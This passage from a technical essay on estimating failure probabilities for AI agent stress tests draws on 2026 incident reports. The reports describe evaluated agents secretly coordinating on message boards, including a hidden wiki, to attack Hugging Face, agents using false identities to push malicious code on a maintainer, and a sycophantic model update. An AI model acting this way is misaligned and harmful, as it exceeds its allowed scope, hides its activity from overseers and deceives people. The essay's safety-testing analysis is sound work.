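The tester applies every prior to the same 50,000 runs, so only the prior can change the ranking. If the probability of a disturbance depends on what the agents have just done, the tester calculates the weight separately for each run. The tester also has to check how evenly the weights are spread. If a few sequences have most of the weight under one prior, the pool contains too few of the events that are likely under that prior, and the tester needs more runs.

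#### Repeating the searches

Next, the tester runs AST and a failure sampler under each of the two priors, with 20 random seeds per combination, for a total of 80 searches. Someone who does not know which prior produced each failure then sorts the failures by cause.

The tester then checks how often two runs of the same search program report the same leading cause. If the runs agree in 90 per cent of pairs with the same prior but only 30 per cent of pairs with different priors, the prior has a large effect. If they agree in 30 per cent of pairs either way, the search is too erratic to reveal any effect of the prior. If a search's results differ from the ranking from the fixed pool, the tester should check whether the search missed a more likely failure or ranks single paths instead of classes.

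It would also help to score each reported failure under the other prior. For example, a failure found with hand-set probabilities could be compared with the most likely failure under a prior estimated from logs. If the most likely failure is only 1.5 times as probable under that prior, the hand-set probabilities have done little harm, but if it is 10,000 times as probable, the engineers would be working on the wrong problem.

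User behaviour would be a practical place to start, because Zhou and colleagues have already measured how much more often people send short messages than a simulated user does. A tester could build a pool of conversations with many short turns and score it twice, once using the frequency of short messages from people and once using the simulated user's, while leaving the agent and every message unchanged.

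## What recorded incidents show about assumed probabilities

Until someone runs that experiment, testers can compare their priors with past failures. In the summer of 2026, AI agents under evaluation twice acted against outside organisations, and the published accounts contain enough numbers to check some common assumptions.

### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents tasks from a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit security flaws. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, but some found a way to leave messages for each other, and many then took part in breaking into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let researchers from Redwood Research and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examine its records. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning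 and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents used the main message board to send each other more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

Suppose a tester had assumed that each of these 1,200 agents would join with a probability of 10 per cent, independently of the others. The expected number is 120, with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{1200 \times 0.1 \times 0.9} \approx 10.4.$$

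The actual number is 56 standard deviations higher, and the probability of 700 or more is below 1 in $10^{370}$. METR's figure is approximate because its researchers relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, but an error of 100 in either direction would make no practical difference here.

This calculation rules out the two assumptions together, but not independence alone, because a high individual rate could produce the same total as a shared cause. If each of the 1,200 agents had joined independently with a probability of 58 per cent, the expected number would be about 700. The result also depends on which agents the tester counts, since the 1,200 are only those that found the board. OpenAI has not published how many it launched. If it launched 20,000, 3.5 per cent of them joined, and a tester who had assumed that rate for each agent would have expected 700 without assuming any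 dependence.

The timing is better evidence of dependence. On the morning of 11 July, one agent made a breakthrough and shared it. The share of agents on the board taking part in the attack then rose from about 20 per cent to over 90 per cent the same day. The transcripts show agents reading about the discovery and dropping other work to join in. (The share among all 1,200 is lower, probably because many of them were not running at the time.)

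A simple common cause can produce this pattern. Suppose there is a 1 in 11 chance that some agent makes a useful discovery and shares it. Each agent joins with a probability of 90 per cent if that happens and 2 per cent if it doesn't. The average chance per agent is still 10 per cent, but the probability that at least 700 join is now about 9 per cent.

#### What else the agents shared

About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on one internal research model. OpenAI explains in its technical report on the incident (2026) that this model was in training while agents were already using an earlier improvised message board. The training rewarded some of this behaviour, which probably made the model more likely to come up with the idea of building a board later. The agents therefore shared a learned habit as well as a way to communicate. The 95 per cent figure does not show how much more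 likely agents on this model were to join than agents on GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved, because the reports do not give the number of agents launched with each.

Agents' use of the board also depended on the task. No model had ever solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, and some of these were probably impossible. These unsolved tasks were 22 per cent of the benchmark but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as any other. This may be partly because agents spent longer on unsolved tasks, since OpenAI found that agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to use the board. A disturbance model should still include the event that a task cannot be done as set, and let the probability of misbehaviour depend on it. A purchasing agent could face such a task if its instructions required an item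 that no supplier sells.

#### One outcome, not 1,200

The incident gives little information about how often a message board would grow this large. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026) describes at least six places where the agents communicated. One board started five hours before the main one, on the same software, but never became as popular. One large board among these is a poor basis for estimating a rate, especially since the boards drew their users from the same group of agents.

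Cotra, one of METR's investigators, says she had assumed that a few agents broke out separately, that one agent had launched several others, or that the evaluation was designed for groups. She did not expect 1,200 separate agents to find each other and organise. Her account is from memory, but it illustrates a limit of expert elicitation. If a tester had asked experts to divide the probability among those three explanations, even a well-calibrated panel would have assigned no probability to what actually happened.

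### Ten runs out of 122

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a smaller incident later in July. It ran a simulated hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) says that an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the internet in 10 of these runs. In the most serious case, an agent created false identities to persuade a software maintainer to accept malicious code, but the maintainer refused.

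Ten of 122 is 8.2 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from 4.5 to 14.4 per cent. The breakdown below follows from AISI's statement that GPT-5.6 Sol was responsible in one run and Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, in the rest.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | Rate | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 11 to 35% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 0.5 to 15% |
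| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 to 8% |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8% | 4.5 to 14% |

The overall rate depends on how often AISI ran each model. If it had used Mythos 5 every time, about 26 of the 122 runs would probably have gone wrong. The five other models averaged only about nine runs each, so they are not necessarily safer. A model with a 25 per cent chance of misbehaving in each run would still have a 7.5 per cent chance of completing nine runs without an incident.

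The intervals also assume that the runs were independent, but they were not. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, along with accounts and files that later agents found and used. AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions and traced most to one sustained line of activity. If this dependence tripled the variance of the overall rate, its interval would widen to 3 to 21 per cent.

More runs would have narrowed the interval, but only for the same test conditions. AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The challenge was hard, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions led the agent to treat it as unsolvable within the rules. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

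After the July attack, OpenAI measured how often a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model had the instructions and software that OpenAI uses in its products. A hundredfold drop would take AISI's overall rate from 8 per cent, or about 1 in 12, to about 1 in 1,200. Nobody has shown that the same factor applies to AISI's rate, and the two organisations measured different actions. Still, a tester who used AISI's 8 per cent in a disturbance model for ordinary booking agents could easily be wrong by a factor of 100.

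### Updates that reached many users

Neither incident shows how often a supplier releases a faulty update, but developers have described a few such updates themselves. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that OpenAI's automated evaluations and a trial with a small group of users had looked good, although some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off.

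A disturbance model with independent changes for each user would have given this event practically no probability. OpenAI's account also mentions five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness in about a year, which gives some idea of exposure. If the April update was one of them, Walley's rule with $s = 2$ puts the chance that such an update is faulty between 14 and 43 per cent. These figures are probably too high for updates in general. OpenAI published its account because an update had failed, so the count had to include at least one failure, and suppliers have no reason to write about a run of uneventful updates.

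A shared fault may also affect some users repeatedly and others not at all. In *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), Anthropic described a fault that sent some requests for its Claude Sonnet 4 model to the wrong servers, which made the replies worse. A routine change to how it distributed traffic then increased the number of requests affected, which reached 16 per cent of that model's requests in the worst hour. Once a request had gone to a wrong server, later requests in the same conversation usually went there too.

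If each request in a ten-request conversation during that hour had an independent 16 per cent chance of going to the wrong server, all ten would go wrong in only about one conversation in 90 million. If each conversation instead stayed on its first server, with the same 16 per cent chance of that server being the wrong one, all ten would go wrong in about one conversation in six. An agent that can recover from one bad reply but not from ten in a row would almost never fail in the first case but would fail often in the second.

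### Failures that nobody reports

If a class of failure $C$ happens $n_C$ times and each case has probability $r_C$ of becoming public, the expected number of reports is $n_C r_C$. A count of reports therefore ranks failures correctly only if they are about equally likely to become public. Suppose agents make 10,000 payments at outdated prices and break into 10 companies. If 1 in 10,000 of the wrong payments and half of the break-ins become public, the record will contain one wrong payment and five break-ins.

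The incidents of 2026 were discovered partly because they left obvious traces. AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers that its general monitoring had flagged. At OpenAI, an alert on 19 July led investigators to the agents, six days after the attack on Hugging Face ended and three days after Hugging Face disclosed it. An agent that quietly gave customers wrong information would probably not have triggered either alert.

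Even conspicuous activity can go unnoticed for months. TechSpot reports that a group of OpenAI agents used an obscure German-language programming wiki as a message board for about six weeks. Outside researchers discovered this only months later and reconstructed around 18,000 posts. AISI is now searching its past evaluations for similar behaviour, so the number of known cases may rise even if agents do not change.

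Companies also influence what outsiders learn. OpenAI chose the dates of METR's investigation, agreed on its questions with METR, and could remove non-public information from the report. METR's researchers write that they worried about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators. They say this affected some of their decisions about wording and redactions, but they stand by their conclusions.

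A tester cannot estimate the rate of incidents from a list of known ones, even if the tester knows how many comparable runs there were. Recent incidents are also hard to classify because their causes may stay unclear for some time. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

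Incidents can give a lower limit on a rate when the tester knows the exposure, because unreported cases can only raise the true number. If one failure of a certain class is known from 1,000 comparable evaluations, the 95 per cent lower limit is about 1 in 20,000 per evaluation. This limit is valid only if the tester defined the class before the failure happened, because a class chosen after reading about an incident is certain to contain at least one case.

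### A retrospective test

A tester can check a prior against an incident by writing the prior using only information available before the incident, then seeing where the prior ranks it. The result depends heavily on the cutoff date and on whose information the tester uses.

Suppose a tester had estimated probabilities at the end of April 2026 using only public sources. *Agents of Chaos*, which was already online, warned that agents coordinating over shared channels could produce new kinds of failure. It also mentioned Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that had 2.6 million registered agents within weeks. The tester could have listed unsanctioned coordination as a possible failure, but would have had no rate for it. *Agents of Chaos* says there was little evidence about which failures occur in practice. A tester who trusted that OpenAI's agents were isolated would have left unsanctioned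 coordination out, which amounts to giving it a probability of zero.

OpenAI's staff knew much more by 7 July, when the company resumed its cyber evaluations. An internal team had seen agents using a message board in late May. On 27 June, staff traced an alert to agents in an ExploitGym run that were using another board. On 5 July, they found that agents had gained administrator-level control of the shared software behind it. OpenAI then introduced new restrictions and replaced the software. These changes justified lowering the probability of renewed coordination, but any prior written with this information should still have ranked it among the most likely disturbances.

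Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these events as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incident response did not recognise the message board's significance at the time. A tester should therefore run the test twice, once with a prior based on what the organisation had on record and once with a prior based on what the people who set the probabilities knew. If the failure ranks high under the organisation's records but low under what those people knew, the problem was communication inside the company, and a better method of estimating probabilities would not have solved it.

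Both priors have to exclude what OpenAI learned only after the attack. This includes the rise in serious unauthorised communication during the model's training, which it learned about from reviews, and the figure of 93 per cent for unsolved tasks, which comes from the later investigation.

#### Choosing the classes

Any reasonable prior would give the exact sequence of events in July a negligible probability and would rank a class as broad as "an agent does something unsafe" high. The tester needs a class of intermediate breadth, such as "many agents coordinate on an action outside their tasks", and has to choose it without being guided by the incident. One way is to take the classes from a risk list written before the cutoff date. Another is to ask a language model to rank them, using a model whose training data ends before that date and so cannot include the incident.

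#### Scoring the prior

To compare two priors, the tester divides the incident's probability under one by its probability under the other. Suppose the chance of a mass attack per large evaluation is 1 in 11 under one prior, as in the common-cause example, and 1 in 1,000 under a more optimistic one. A single attack then favours the first prior by a factor of about 91.

Each evaluation in which nothing happened also counts, favouring the optimistic prior by a factor of about 1.1, so 48 of them would cancel the effect of the attack. A tester who scored only the incidents would always prefer the more pessimistic prior and end up giving every failure a high probability. But no realistic number of uneventful evaluations could make up for the probability that the independent model gave the attack, which was below 1 in $10^{370}$.

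A new incident tests a revised prior more fairly than the incident that prompted the revision. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack on 21 July, and the unsanctioned actions at AISI began on 25 July. AISI concedes that it was too slow to reconsider its earlier judgement that open internet access was an acceptable risk. A tester could write a prior from OpenAI's first disclosure alone and check how highly it ranks the failure seen in AISI's runs, an agent acting against outside organisations. A high ranking would support using that prior for other cyber evaluations with the usual filters switched off, but would be little evidence of how well it suits twenty agents that order stock for shops.
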